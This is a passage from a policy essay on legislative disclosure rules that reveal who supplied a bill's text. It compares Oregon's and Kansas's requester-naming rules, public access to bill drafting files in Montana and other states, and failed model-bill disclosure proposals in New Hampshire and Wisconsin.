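A format would help auditors find shared text, but a disclosure rule could show them who supplied it. Oregon has had such a rule, *ORS § 171.127*, since 1975. It requires every measure to name any organization, agency or person outside the legislature at whose "specific formal request" a member introduces it. The law defines a formal request as providing a drafted measure, so it covers model bills. The chief sponsor must sign a statement that the bill names everyone who made such a request.

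The rule depends on the sponsor's honesty and knowledge, and the section sets no penalty. According to the Oregon Legislature's *"At the request of…" Criteria*, the chief clerk's office accepts names as sponsors submit them, corrects obvious typos and generally does no research. It prints no description after a name, so a lobbyist could appear without mention of a client. An audit can therefore treat a name on an Oregon bill as good evidence of who supplied the draft, but should treat a missing name as only weak evidence that nobody did.

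A broader rule in the Kansas House, *House Resolution No. 6004* (2025), requires each House bill to name the person, agency or organization, if any, that requested its introduction. The requester may not have written any of the bill, but an auditor can ask them who did. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) reports that committees sponsor almost 85 percent of Kansas bills, and that finding out who wanted one used to mean questioning several legislators or watching videos of meetings. Now HB 2527, on electricity rates, names a lobbyist for Evergy, the state's largest electricity company, as the requester. Some groups also announce their own requests. The Kansas Agribusiness Retailers Association's *2026 Kansas Capitol Review* (2026) says the association requested HB 2476, under which a federally registered pesticide label would satisfy any state duty to warn of hazards.

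The Kansas House adopted the rule in 2021, but its technology staff needed three years to put the names on the bills, which suggests that a national bill format would take far longer. The rule does not bind the Senate, whose president, Ty Masterson, said the idea didn't scare him but that people tend to know who is behind a bill anyway. That may be true of people who work in the statehouse, but the newspapers' interviews showed that it is less true of sponsors.

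David Adkins, a former Kansas legislator who heads the Council of State Governments, raised more serious objections. He worried that the requesters' names would make lawmaking look "transactional", like sponsors' stickers on a racing car, and said they might let legislators decide how to vote without reading the bill. Both effects are plausible, but legislators short of time already rely on cues such as the sponsor's party, and the requester's name is at least a relevant cue.

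Rules for lobbyists are more common but reveal less about authorship. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, told the Associated Press that at least seven states make lobbyists report on specific measures: Colorado, Delaware, Maine, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio and Utah.

### Open drafting files

The best evidence is often in the file that a drafting office keeps on each bill. The Montana Legislative Services Division says that its files, known as "junque files", typically include emails with lobbyists and may include draft language given to the bill drafter. In Wisconsin, where the files are open, one showed in 2014 that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But more than half of the states keep these files confidential. Illinois, which has had several of the disputed AI bills,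 does so even after a bill is introduced.

Public access to bill draft files can be fragile. Montana's were open for 30 years, according to Montana Public Radio's *Judge rules Montana lawmakers must make bill draft info public* (2025). *Litigation Update for Saslav v. Howe* (Coles, 2025), a memo by a lawyer on the legislature's staff, describes what followed. In July 2024 a state court held that legislators have a privilege against being forced to reveal their motives or deliberations, and staff began redacting the files. Two people who had requested files sued, and news organizations joined them. In January 2025 another court ordered staff to hand over complete copies. The state appealed, and the case was still before the Montana Supreme Court in late October 2025.

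The privilege is worthwhile because legislators may need to think aloud with their staff. It fits an outsider's draft less well, because the draft reveals what the outsider wanted. A rule could make the text that outsiders send in public while keeping legislators' own notes confidential. According to *LD 753* (Caswell, 2021), Maine exempted drafts and working papers from its public records law only for the sessions in which legislators prepared or considered them, so an auditor there might just have to wait until the session ends.

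### Proposals that failed or went too far

New Hampshire legislators have twice proposed requiring bills to cite the model legislation they draw on. HB 441, from 2019, would have applied when an organization "formally adopts and distributes model acts" to officials in more than one state and a member used one for a similar bill, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB441 (2020) Detail* (2019). The House sent it to further study. A 2022 bill would have put the organization's name in the official analysis printed with each bill, but the House rejected it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1084 (2022)*. The 2019 wording would have covered ALEC, whose board approves its model bills, but might not have covered Workday, which could say that it had never formally adopted the draft it was sharing.

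Other proposals would regulate the groups that supply the text. Wisconsin's AB 976, from the 2017–2018 session, would have applied the lobbying law to attempts to influence action on model legislation, with a criminal penalty. In a newspaper column, *Lawmakers put their names on copycat bills*, Corbin (2023) called for a $10 million fine for supplying a model bill without registering as a lobbyist, and a $1 million fine and 30 days in jail for legislators who failed to disclose any phrase from a special interest group. Penalties on that scale would punish sponsors who do not know who wrote their bills, and would give those who do know a strong reason to leave no record.

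The Oregon and Kansas rules apply when a legislator files a bill, so neither requires a name on an exemption that a committee adds later. For AI bills, this gap matters more than the size of any fine. Extending the rules to amendments would require only one more line on each amendment, naming whoever supplied its text.
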